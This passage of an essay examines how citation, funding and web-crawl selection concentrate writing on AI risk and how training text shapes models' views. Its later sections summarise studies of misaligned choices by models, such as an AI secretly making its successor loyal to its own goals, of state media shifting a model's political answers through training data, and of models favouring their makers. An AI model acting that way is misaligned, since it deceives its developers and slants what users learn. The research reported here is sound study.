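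The appointment seemed to have a much larger effect when Azoulay and colleagues controlled only for the quality of the scientist instead of pairing individual papers. Many simpler comparisons of famous and obscure authors probably exaggerate the effect of fame for the same reason.

Azoulay and colleagues also describe a natural experiment by Simcoe and Waguespack on proposals for internet standards. Announcements sometimes shortened the list of authors to "et al.", which hid some names more or less at random. Hiding an eminent author's name made people less likely to download the proposal than hiding a less eminent author's name did. As with Rayleigh's manuscript, the text was the same whether or not the name appeared, but here there were enough cases to rule out chance.

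Early success can have larger effects on money than on citations. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared Dutch researchers whose applications for an early-career grant had scored just above or just below the cutoff. The two groups should have been about equally promising, but over the next eight years the narrow winners received more than twice as much funding as the narrow losers. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied for later grants less often. An early failure can therefore hold researchers back even if later reviewers treat everyone fairly.

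### How much does the advantage accumulate?

A 12 percent boost is hard to reconcile with the dramatic outcomes of the two-paper example. Azoulay and colleagues found that the boost was short-lived and concentrated in papers published shortly before the appointment. If extra citations kept attracting more, the gap should have lasted. But these scientists were already well established, as were those who wrote the comparison papers. The study therefore provides little evidence about the difference between having some reputation and having none, which is where luck matters most in the two-paper example.

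Price's rule also gets the effect of age wrong. Papers usually attract fewer citations as they get older, but the rule implies that the oldest papers should be the most cited, since they have had the longest to accumulate citations. Simkin and Roychowdhury correct this by assuming that authors start from recent papers and copy references from them. An old paper then continues to be cited only if a recent paper cited it, and most old papers eventually stop being cited.

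Other models account for a paper's quality. Simkin and Roychowdhury discuss one in which each paper has a "fitness" that affects how readily it attracts citations. A small difference in fitness can completely change the long-run result. In the example of the two papers, if each of A's citations is 10 percent more effective than each of B's at attracting another, A's share tends towards 100 percent, even if B gets an early lead.

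However, the long run can take a very long time to arrive. B's count grows roughly as A's count to the power 1/1.1, so when A has 10,000 citations, which few papers ever receive, B will typically still have several thousand. Early luck can determine which paper is ahead for as long as anyone is interested in the subject if the two differ little in quality, but a much better paper soon overtakes. Whether cumulative advantage matters therefore depends on how much the competing sources differ and how long they compete.

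### Are citations becoming more unequal?

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2009), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, found that citations were becoming more widely spread. If cumulative advantage were the dominant force, one might expect them to become steadily more concentrated. The finding held on three measures: the proportion of papers that received any citations, the proportion needed to account for a given share of all citations, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI). Kozlowski and colleagues later showed that the decline in uncited papers accounts for much of the trend.

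Nielsen and Andersen (2021), in *Global citation inequality is on the rise*, counted citations by author instead. Among about four million scientists, the most-cited 1 percent increased their share of citations from 14 percent in 2000 to 21 percent in 2015. This is compatible with the earlier result. Suppose every paper receives ten citations. If leading scientists put their names on twice as many papers and everyone else's output stays the same, citations become more concentrated among authors even though every paper still has ten. Nielsen and Andersen found that the top 1 percent had also increased their share of publications, partly through collaboration.

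Neither trend shows whether prominence causes further prominence. Citations can become more concentrated among authors because successful scientists run larger teams, and less concentrated among papers because reference lists get longer and cover more of the literature.

Cumulative advantage may also depend on the size of a field. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. When a field published more papers each year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of the most-cited papers changed less from year to year. New papers were less likely to join that list, and those that did rarely joined it by gradually gathering attention.

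Chu and Evans suggest that people in a crowded field cannot keep up with new ideas, so they fall back on works that everyone recognises. This applies Merton's argument about reading to whole fields. The evidence is observational, and large fields differ from small ones in ways other than size. A mature field may also have found its best foundational papers. But if Chu and Evans are right, more writing about a subject won't necessarily lead people to cite a wider variety of work.

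### From scientists to AI systems

An AI system can contribute to cumulative advantage only if it responds to some signal of prominence. The signal could be visible, such as a citation count or a high position in search results. It could also come from training data, where a famous institute's name appears thousands of times and an obscure one's hardly at all. Experiments that hide authors and citation counts can test the influence of visible signals, but not of a reputation the model has already learned. If models resemble the readers in Azoulay and colleagues' study, reputation should influence them most on claims that are hard to check, such as estimates of the probability of human extinction.

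Cumulative advantage also requires repeated selection, with each round depending on the results of the last. A chatbot may recommend sources millions of times, but its learned preferences stay the same until developers retrain it. If it recommends one report 70 percent of the time, it will keep recommending it at that rate until then. People could therefore see the same few sources most of the time without any advantage accumulating.

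Finally, being selected must make a source more prominent the next time. A scientist's citation does this automatically because it enters a public record that others can read and copy. A chatbot's citation in a private conversation affects later selections only if the reader goes on to cite or link to the source, or if AI-written text that mentions it reaches the web and is used by search engines and later models. Otherwise, the citation is like a download in the music experiment that is never added to the counts other listeners see.

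## How concentrated is the writing on AI risk?

People disagree about which writing counts as being about AI risk, so it is hard to check whether a few sources account for much of it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this definition conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. A paper about biased hiring tools counts as AI safety under the simple definition, but other counts treat it as ethics, which changes every institution's share.

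### Two communities at the conferences

The largest count treats safety and ethics as separate fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords, such as "power-seeking" for safety or "algorithmic bias" for ethics, and used a language model to discard those whose main topic was something else. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 had only safety keywords, 2,959 had only ethics keywords, and 609 had both.

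So neither community dominates these conferences. The safety keywords also included "jailbreaking", "explainability" and "human feedback", so many of the safety papers probably have little to do with catastrophe.

Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of these links, 83.1 percent stayed within one community, compared with about half if safety and ethics specialists had picked co-authors at random. This figure measures how separate the communities are, not whether one dominates. Two communities of equal size that never worked together would score 100 percent, but a model trained on the writing of both would still be trained on as much from one as from the other.

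The 83.1 percent figure also overstates the separation, since 51 percent of the authors in the network had used both kinds of keyword. Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9 percent of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent expected by chance. But they connect only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

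According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers provide more than 85 percent of the connections between the safety and ethics communities. The detailed results are about authors rather than papers, and the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent. Most of this apparent bottleneck therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and would appear however the authors were divided into two groups.

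The count also leaves out preprints, books, company reports and web forums. This matters more for AI safety than for most fields because, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Much of what a model reads about loss of control probably never appeared at a conference.

### Which institutions get the citations?

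*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, crediting each institution for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. By this count, the universities produced 438 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, and the companies produced 255. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

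A single missing paper can change such totals greatly. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions has about 13,000 citations, but Strauss and colleagues report that it seems to be absent from their data. Including it would raise OpenAI's total for all research on generative AI from about 17,700 citations to 30,700. Many people cite the paper because they use its method, whatever they think about the dangers of AI, so citations to a laboratory are a poor guide to the influence of its views on risk.

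The companies' most-cited safety work concerns alignment (making models behave as intended) and testing, while ethics and bias are far more prominent in the universities' work. A keyword search of all the generative AI papers found 53 on misinformation from the universities and 8 from the companies. A model trained mainly on the companies' papers would learn much more about how models behave before release than about what happens when people use them.

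These figures can't give any institution's share of the whole field, because Strauss and colleagues chose the eleven institutions in advance. They included no independent institutes and no universities outside the United States.

Research on AI bias is concentrated too, as well as research on catastrophic risk. In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) analysed 692 papers on AI bias. Of these, 48.7 percent had first authors in the United States, and the Gini coefficient across the 52 contributing countries was 0.78. Here too, the coefficient depends on who is counted, and adding the roughly 140 countries that contributed nothing would raise it to about 0.94.

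The Gini coefficient across institutions was lower, at 0.59 when Shrestha and colleagues counted all authors and 0.39 when they counted only first authors. The second figure covers 369 institutions with fewer than two papers each on average, which limits how high the coefficient can be. Citations were much more uneven. The median paper had 9 citations and the mean was 93.5, which implies that the three most-cited papers received more than a fifth of the total. The sample came mainly from English-language databases, so it probably exaggerates the American share. But critics of the attention given to extinction also work in a literature where a few papers and one country are very prominent.

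### Who pays for the work?

Funding is more concentrated than anything in the citation data. Manifund, itself a small funder, lists rough totals for the main philanthropic funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated on 1 November 2026. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The shares and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) below are calculated from Manifund's totals.

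| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| All other listed funders | $157 million | $852 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72 percent | 54 percent |
| HHI | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Counting by fund can also hide a common donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is listed as a separate funder, but Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the $63 million in grants it recommended in its main 2026 round.

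But the list leaves out government funding and the laboratories' spending on their own researchers. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data study on the web forum LessWrong, reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. If so, Coefficient Giving's share of all funding is much smaller than its share of philanthropy. Much of the money also goes to experiments, training programmes and events, so the 72 percent share of grants can't be read as a share of the writing.

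### What nobody has counted

There is no good count of who produces the other writing about AI risk, including news stories, blog posts, forum threads and policy papers. This writing may influence a language model more than the research papers do. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four ways the safety community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building (through career advice and forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Citation counts mostly cover the research papers.

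Counting by institution could also understate concentration. A talk announcement from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy describes members of this community as dispersed across technology companies, academia and policy organisations. Ten reports from ten institutions may share one framing if their authors learned the subject on the same forum. Counting by institution can overstate concentration too, since two researchers at one university may disagree about almost everything.

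A better count would start with a public collection of training data. Researchers could pull out the passages about AI risk, record how each one frames the subject, and trace the claims in it to the people who first made them. News stories that report the same survey would then be counted under a single origin.

### How many framings are available?

A concentrated literature can still contain many views. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks extracted from 74 documents, each of which proposes a general classification of AI risks. It sorts the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The documents attribute 42 percent of the risks to AI systems and 38 percent to human decisions, so the near-unanimous focus on loss of control in the models' answers does not appear in them, though Kauk asked the models only about extinction.

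Coverage was uneven. More than 75 percent of the documents covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, and more than 75 percent covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The second domain includes both misaligned goals and ordinary problems such as unreliable performance, so its figure doesn't show how many documents discussed loss of control. Only 7 percent covered risks from AI systems interacting with one another, and 3 percent covered the welfare of AI systems. The average document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a model that relied on a single document would probably miss most of them.

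The repository gives an obscure classification the same weight as a famous one, and it excludes documents about a single kind of risk and anything not in English. It therefore shows which risks a model could read about, but not how often it would come across each.

Prominence also influenced the repository. Slattery and colleagues based their list of domains on an existing classification of language-model risks, which they chose partly because it was among the most cited. It supplied six of their seven domains. They added the seventh because many risks from the failure of AI systems did not fit the classification.

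A list of risks says little about how the dangers fit together or what to do about them. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three rival narratives, using one text for each:

| Text | Main danger | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *The Problem* | Misaligned superintelligence wipes out humanity | Governments jointly halt or strictly limit development |
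| Marc Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Fear and regulation cause stagnation | Entrepreneurs build faster, with little regulation |
| Distributed AI Research Institute, *Research Philosophy* | Technology entrenches present injustice | Affected communities shape technology and refuse harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three narratives treat the course of AI as largely predetermined and so narrow the choice of policies. This claim fits the third text poorly, because they describe that text as presenting AI as something people can reshape or reject. They also use only one manifesto for each narrative, so their comparison is not evidence of how common any of the narratives is.

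The podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed give a rough idea of the variety within one narrative. The 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk in these interviews rested on dozens of different mechanisms. The most common, a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans, appeared in 14 chains of reasoning, and technology outpacing human oversight appeared in another 11. Loss of control was the leading theme, but even guests chosen by a single host raised others.

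A narrower set of answers would lose different things in different debates. On existential risk, statements about current facts made up 38.6 percent of the speakers' premises but only 19.0 percent of their underlying disagreements. A model's answers could therefore get all the facts right and appear balanced while relying on one side's forecasts. In the debate about AI companions, a third of the disagreements concerned values, such as whether an artificial friend can be as good as a human one. If some views on those questions disappeared from a model's answers, adding more facts would not restore them.

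### Gatekeeping or a young field?

Funders and laboratories might have caused some of this concentration by controlling who can work on AI risk. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research instead of applications, and that its call for founders filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks a panel of outside organisations, including the established Center for AI Safety, for non-binding opinions on contested grants. The laboratories control data on how people use their systems, which outsiders can't easily replace. Strauss and colleagues attribute the laboratories' choice of topics to commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk, but their counts of papers are much stronger evidence of which topics the laboratories chose than of why they chose them.

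A young field would look concentrated even without gatekeepers. If ten groups did most of the early work, later authors will cite those ten, however fair everyone is. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found in *AI safety* that research had grown substantially only since 2015 and that most of the technical problems were still open. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that a record number of organisations started in 2024, even as money and attention gathered around a few names.

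The same study found that funding and research attention rarely match. Interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, received about 37 times the scientific attention that its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while governance received more funding than its publications would predict. This is evidence against the idea that philanthropists decide what gets written simply by funding it. It is weaker evidence about the laboratories, because they pay for much interpretability research themselves, and the salaries they pay don't appear as grants.

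The two explanations can both be true, since cumulative advantage in grants would favour early groups even if no funder wanted to exclude anyone. If the field is concentrated because it is young, the early groups' share should fall and the range of framings should widen as others join. But if gatekeepers are responsible, the number of organisations could double while the framings stay the same, because most newcomers would need money from funders with similar views. Coefficient Giving's falling share of philanthropy doesn't show which explanation matters more, since many of the other funders on the list also focus on catastrophic risk. To find out, researchers would need to count the framings in the newcomers' writing.

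Grant decisions offer a sharper test. In a 2026 round run by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications but only 33 received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects went unfunded. Someone could compare what the funded projects and these unfunded ones publish over the next few years, as with the Dutch researchers on either side of a funding cutoff. The grants averaged about $30,000, so a small effect here would not rule out a large one from the biggest funders.

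Researchers could also compare what grantees wrote before and after their first grant. If their framing of AI risk moved closer to the funder's, that would suggest influence. If it stayed the same, the funder may still have narrowed the literature by funding people who already agreed with it, particularly if the applicants it rejected stopped writing about AI risk.

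## Does the selection of training text favour well-linked sites?

An institute's lead in citations or grants can affect pretraining only if the institute's writing reaches the training data, and developers discard most of the web before training. They often start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on filtered versions of the archive. Filtered Common Crawl data supplied more than 80 percent of the tokens for GPT-3.

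A web page goes through several steps before it becomes training text, and its site's prominence can help at one step and hurt at another. A crawler (a program that fetches pages) must find the page's address and have enough budget to fetch it. Developers then filter pages for quality, remove duplicates and decide how much weight to give each kind of text.

### Finding and fetching pages

Between 2013 and 2016, Common Crawl got most of its new addresses from lists that other organisations donated. When the donations dwindled, it needed its own way to find good pages, and simply following every link leads a crawler into spam. It chose to rank sites by harmonic centrality, a score that rises with the number of other sites that reach a site through few links. The score of a site x is

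H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from another site y to x. Sites with no path to x add nothing. Suppose the web consists of four sites with these links:

critic's blog → magazine → institute ← university

The magazine and the university link directly to the institute, so each adds 1 to its score. The blog is two links away and adds 1/2, for a total of 2.5. The magazine scores 1, and the blog and the university score 0. The blog's author may have linked to the magazine only to attack its article about the institute, but the link still raises the institute's score. If the institute linked back to the blog, the blog's score would rise from 0 to 2.

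Harmonic centrality favours heavily linked sites less than a count of links does. If ten million sites can each reach a famous site in three steps, and the famous site links to a new blog, they can reach the blog in four. The blog then has about three quarters of the famous site's score, even if it has one incoming link and the famous site has a million. But small differences in score still matter when a crawler applies a cutoff.

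Common Crawl uses the score in the first two steps. According to Baack, Common Crawl's database held about 25 billion addresses in August 2023, and centrality helped determine which newly found addresses it added. Each monthly crawl fetched only three to five billion. A site had to score above a threshold to be included, and the higher it scored, the more of its pages the crawler fetched. Pages that had not been fetched recently got extra points, but about half of each crawl still consisted of addresses from earlier crawls. Wikipedia was included in every crawl, while sites with lower scores were included in some but not others.

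Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, describe a crawler that still uses site budgets and centrality thresholds. They fitted a simple model to the crawls of 2020 to 2025 and estimated that about 40 percent of domains form a persistent core, which the crawler fetches every time. The model assumes that core sites never disappear, and a site may persist for reasons other than its links. They also point out that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched, so an early disadvantage can be permanent.

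This favours prominent sites, but it is not cumulative advantage by itself, because being crawled does not gain a site any new links. Crawling a site more deeply reveals only its outgoing links, which cannot raise its own score. In the example, the institute's score stays at 2.5 after it links to the blog. Outgoing links do raise the scores of the sites they lead to, so a deep crawl of a popular forum could help the institutes its members often cite. The rankings also change slowly. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a Common Crawl Foundation study, found that sites' centrality ranks still correlated at 0.85 or more after about 15 months.

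Baack reports that very prominent sites such as Facebook and *The New York Times* block Common Crawl from most or all of their pages. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that uneven blocking may skew training text towards low-quality or polarised content. For AI risk, uneven blocking could also shift the balance from newspapers to advocates, because an institute that wants to spread its views has more reason to let crawlers in than a newspaper that sells subscriptions.

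### Do well-linked sites have better text?

Larger budgets for central sites might be justified if their pages were better. To test this, Ostendorff took about three million pages from 532,628 sites in Common Crawl's crawl of February and March 2024 and scored them with ten classifiers, programs that predict how useful a page will be for training. Ostendorff then simulated crawlers that could fetch only 10 percent of the pages. One visited sites in random order and another in order of centrality. A third, idealised crawler used advance information about which sites had the highest proportion of good pages.

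Depending on the classifier, the centrality order collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as the random order, and the idealised crawler collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. Ordering by centrality also cut the number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk) from 422 to 223, which probably means fewer countries and languages. This drop is weaker evidence about the range of views on AI risk in English, since rival institutes often share the same few endings. All the pages came from a crawl that centrality had already shaped, so the simulation can't show what is on sites that Common Crawl never visited.

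Across 5.65 million sites, Ostendorff also found almost no correlation (−0.08) between the proportion of a site's known pages that Common Crawl fetched and the proportion of those fetched pages that were high-quality. If unfetched pages resemble fetched ones from the same site, this single crawl missed about 58 million high-quality pages at addresses it already knew. Among the sites that Ostendorff could categorise, news outlets and scholarly repositories accounted for most of the missed pages.

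News and scholarship can have a very large presence in the archive even if the crawler fetches a low percentage of the pages on their sites. If the crawler fetches 200,000 of the million pages it knows of on a newspaper's site, it has covered 20 percent of the site. If it fetches all 50 pages of a blog, it has covered 100 percent, but the newspaper still supplies 4,000 times as many pages.

Ostendorff proposes sampling three pages from each site and then crawling the sites with the best samples more deeply. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages as crawling every site to the same shallow depth. The method would rely less on links and more on classifiers. As Ostendorff acknowledges, languages, regions and kinds of writing that score poorly could then be missing from the crawl itself. Developers could not recover them by choosing a different filter, as they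 can now.

### What happens after the crawl

Developers have found little benefit in using links to choose among pages they have already collected. Several tested Google's PageRank, which gives a site a high score if other high-scoring sites link to it. Ostendorff reports that DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark for comparing ways to select training text, sorted pages into five groups by PageRank. No group produced better models than a random selection.

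*Craw4LLM* (2025) tested a simpler signal, the number of links to each page, in a simulated crawl. According to Ostendorff's summary, models trained on the most-linked pages reached 69.5 percent of the performance that an ideal selection would give. Random crawling reached 78.1 percent, and crawling guided by a text classifier reached 95.3 percent.

Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on differently chosen text and averaged their accuracy over 23 tasks:

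| How the text was chosen | Average accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.8 |
| Highest on a close relative of PageRank | 39.6 |
| Half from central sites, half from peripheral ones | 41.4 |
| Highest scores from a quality classifier | 42.3 |
| Half central, half peripheral, using quality scores too | 43.8 |

The "central" sites in the two mixtures, such as Facebook and Wikipedia, lie on many of the shortest paths between other sites. The peripheral sites included a dance-film company and a personal writing blog. Text from peripheral sites alone raised accuracy on factual knowledge from 34.2 to 35.4 percent, while text from central sites alone lowered it slightly. The benefit of mixing the two is uncertain, since it was 1.6 points for these models but only 0.1 for smaller ones. Still, these results give developers no reason to keep only the best-linked sites.

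These tests measured factual knowledge, reasoning and comprehension. A model could do well on all of them even if its training text left out every critic of a particular institute.

Quality filters usually score a page by its words and ignore its links. The DataComp-LM classifier, for instance, was trained to distinguish ordinary web text from posts on Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and a set of instructions with answers. But a filter can still favour prominent sites if their text tends to be in a style that it scores highly. Among English-language sites, all twelve classifiers in one of Ostendorff's comparisons gave somewhat higher scores to more central sites, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.24. Most writing on AI risk that models learn from is probably in English, so filtering may give prominent institutes a small extra advantage.

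Classifiers also select partly by publisher. Ostendorff found that differences between sites accounted for roughly half of the variation in page scores. A forum with an unusual house style could therefore lose most of its posts, even if their arguments were good.

Some of the differences in scores have little to do with quality. The DataComp-LM classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English ones 0.0005, while a classifier from Nvidia's Nemotron project scored English sites higher. Cruder filters can exclude writing by or about particular groups. The list of banned words behind C4, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl, removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ identities. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that developers' values can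 enter a model through their definition of quality. A filter that rewards calm explanation might keep an institute's guide to AI risk and drop a warehouse worker's angry account of an automated manager. This is only a guess, but scoring both kinds of writing would be an easy way to test it.

Removing duplicates reduces the advantage of prominent sites. Developers often combine many monthly crawls, so an unchanged page on a site that is always included could appear twelve times in a year's text, while a page on a less central site might appear three times. Removing duplicates leaves one copy of each page. It also removes most verbatim copies of a press release, but not paraphrases.

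As a last step, developers decide how much of each kind of text to use. Baack reports that since 2020 they have increasingly added smaller collections that they consider high-quality, such as copies of Wikipedia. Wikipedia thus benefits from both its place in the crawl and this separate addition. Other developers adjust the balance of subjects. Badoni and colleagues describe one such method, WebOrganizer, which sorts pages by topic and format. Its makers trained 512 small models to predict which mixture would do best on two benchmarks.

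That calculation doesn't use links, but it can still change which framings of AI risk a model learns. If a developer doubled the weight of technology pages, articles about misaligned systems would count for more, because they often appear on such pages. An article about a discriminatory hiring tool might be filed under employment or politics and count for less, even if it came from an equally well-known site.

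### How much training text is about AI risk?

The closest thing to a count of writing on AI risk in training text comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed writing about AI from a training collection to see how such writing affects models' behaviour. Their keyword list flagged 9.3 percent of a 500-billion-token collection from DataComp-LM, or about 46 billion tokens. The share of writing on AI risk must be far smaller, because the list flags any page that contains a term such as "large language model" or combines a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". The flagged pages are mainly about science, software, biology, and military or government matters.

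The 9.3 percent figure also partly reflects how Tice and colleagues designed the list. They built it to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans, while removing less than 10 percent of the collection. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, which suited their experiment but makes the figure a poor estimate.

The researchers did not report how much of the flagged text came from safety forums, AI laboratories, arXiv (a website where researchers post papers) or the news. Their keyword list has separate categories for 29 safety organisations and nine laboratories, so they could count how many pages mention each group. But a page that mentions an institute may come from a newspaper or one of the institute's critics.

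*lesswrong_260509*, a 2026 copy of the LessWrong forum, contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. If posts average 2,000 tokens and comments 150, the forum comes to very roughly 230 million tokens, less than 0.05 percent of a collection as large as the one Tice and colleagues used. But it could supply a large share of the text on a narrow subject such as deceptive AI, and when someone asks a model about that subject, this share matters more than the forum's share of the whole collection.

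Academic papers on all subjects make up about 2 percent of one open collection of three trillion tokens, so papers about AI risk must be a very small part of it. News is more prominent in C4, where five of the ten largest sites were news outlets and *The New York Times* ranked fourth. This ranking doesn't show news's total share, because much of C4's text comes from a very large number of smaller sites. Storybench reports that journalists analysing C4 found that the sites they had started with held only 8 percent of its tokens, and then obtained a list of all 15.7 million domains. C4 also dates from 2019, before the *Times* blocked Common Crawl and before ChatGPT made AI risk a regular news story.

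Nobody outside the leading developers can make such a count for their models, because they do not publish their training mixtures. Baack found that OpenAI and Meta had stopped disclosing their sources by the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2. Developers may also license archives or run their own crawlers, which need not follow Common Crawl's rules.

Researchers could make much better counts for open collections. Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (2025) provides statistics on the domains in 96 Common Crawl snapshots and the addresses of pages in C4 and two other filtered collections. Researchers could list the sites of safety institutes, AI laboratories, critics and news outlets, then compare each site's share of the text before and after filtering. If well-linked institutes kept a larger proportion of their pages than obscure ones with a similar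 style, something other than style would have to explain the difference. Researchers would also have to read a sample of the pages, because a newspaper's domain contains football results as well as articles about AI.

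## How do training text and developers shape what models say about AI?

Even if an institute's pages pass every filter, they may not affect a model's answers, because other text may outweigh them or post-training may override them. The best evidence that writing about AI affects models comes from Tice and colleagues, who trained models from scratch on their filtered collection and on several alternatives.

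The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) on about 550 billion tokens each. The first learned from the unaltered collection and the second from the filtered one. The other two learned from the unaltered collection plus synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1 percent of the text. The systems behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other.

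To measure misalignment, the researchers had a language model write 4,174 questions based on blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the harmful action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. A model that chose at random would score 50%.

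| Writing about AI in the training data | Score before post-training | Score after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45 | 34 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 28 |
| Bad behaviour added | 51 | 21 |
| Good behaviour added | 9 | 9 |

The table covers the 2,671 questions whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic documents, so the fall from 45 to 9 percent could partly reflect memorised answers. But on the other 1,503 questions, the good-behaviour documents still cut the score from 40 to 6 percent, while the bad-behaviour documents made no difference.

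All four versions then went through the same post-training. The right-hand column gives their scores when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Before post-training, the good-behaviour version scored 36 points lower than the unaltered one. Afterwards it scored 22 to 29 points lower, depending on the instructions, so most of the effect survived. Removing ordinary web writing about AI had a smaller effect, and a larger share of it faded, from 14 points before post-training to between 4 and 10 afterwards.

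The bad-behaviour version scored lower than the unaltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on bad behaviour early may be easier to correct later. But when they added documents showing bad behaviour only in the last 1 percent of pretraining, the final score was 43 percent, compared with 34 percent for the unaltered version. The effect of a text on the finished model therefore depends on when it appears in training and what training follows.

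This experiment shows that the mix of writing about AI in a model's training text can change which actions the model chooses in simple two-option tests. It didn't measure the model's opinions about AI risk. A model could choose the safe action every time and still put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or 50 percent. The experiment also didn't measure how much any institution's writing influences models, because the added documents were synthetic and the filter removed writing about AI from all kinds of sources.

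OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the worry that stories of malicious AI lead systems to expect AIs to behave that way. If they do, the same stories might also raise a model's estimate of the danger from AI. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could check this by asking them Kauk's question about extinction. If the model trained on filtered text also favoured 10 percent before post-training, the figure would be much less likely to come from published estimates.

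### Can one institution's text change a model's opinions?

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the influence of the Chinese state. The researchers took a version of Llama 2 trained on little Chinese text and continued pretraining separate copies on government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of web pages, all in Chinese. After giving every copy the same post-training in English, they asked each one about China's leaders and political institutions.

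After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Training on the other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, the model trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the model trained on scripted news answered no. Because the two sets of news matched in topic and date, the difference in the models' answers probably came from how the articles presented events.

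Waight and colleagues argue that companies and interest groups could influence models in the same way. That is plausible, but an AI safety institute's reports would probably have much less effect per page than the 6,400 articles did. The model had seen little other Chinese text, and it was trained on the articles last, whereas an institute's reports would be scattered among trillions of tokens and many rival accounts. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents about bad behaviour raised the score, measured before post-training, to 51 percent when spread throughout pretraining and to 74 percent when concentrated at the end, even though the concentrated batch was only about a tenth as large.

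Waight and colleagues also searched an open collection of training text for the state's wording. About 1.6 percent of the Chinese documents shared long passages with state-coordinated news, as did up to 24 percent of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. An institute's wording could likewise reach a model mostly through other people's websites, so counting the pages on the institute's own site would understate how much of its wording is in the training text.

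### How do models treat their own makers?

Developers have much more control over post-training, and they can use it to teach a model which company made it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favour their makers. They gave 21 models, three from each of seven AI companies, 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompt templates to ask, for example, whether a story was accurate or whether it was a reason to regulate the company more. Other models then scored each answer's tone, substance and completeness from 1 to 5, with higher scores for answers more favourable to the company in the story.

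The partiality score measures how much more favourable a company's models are about that company than about others. It adjusts for some models being more favourable about every company, some stories being more damning, and differences between templates and judges. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean completely favourable answers about the model's own maker and completely unfavourable answers about every other company.

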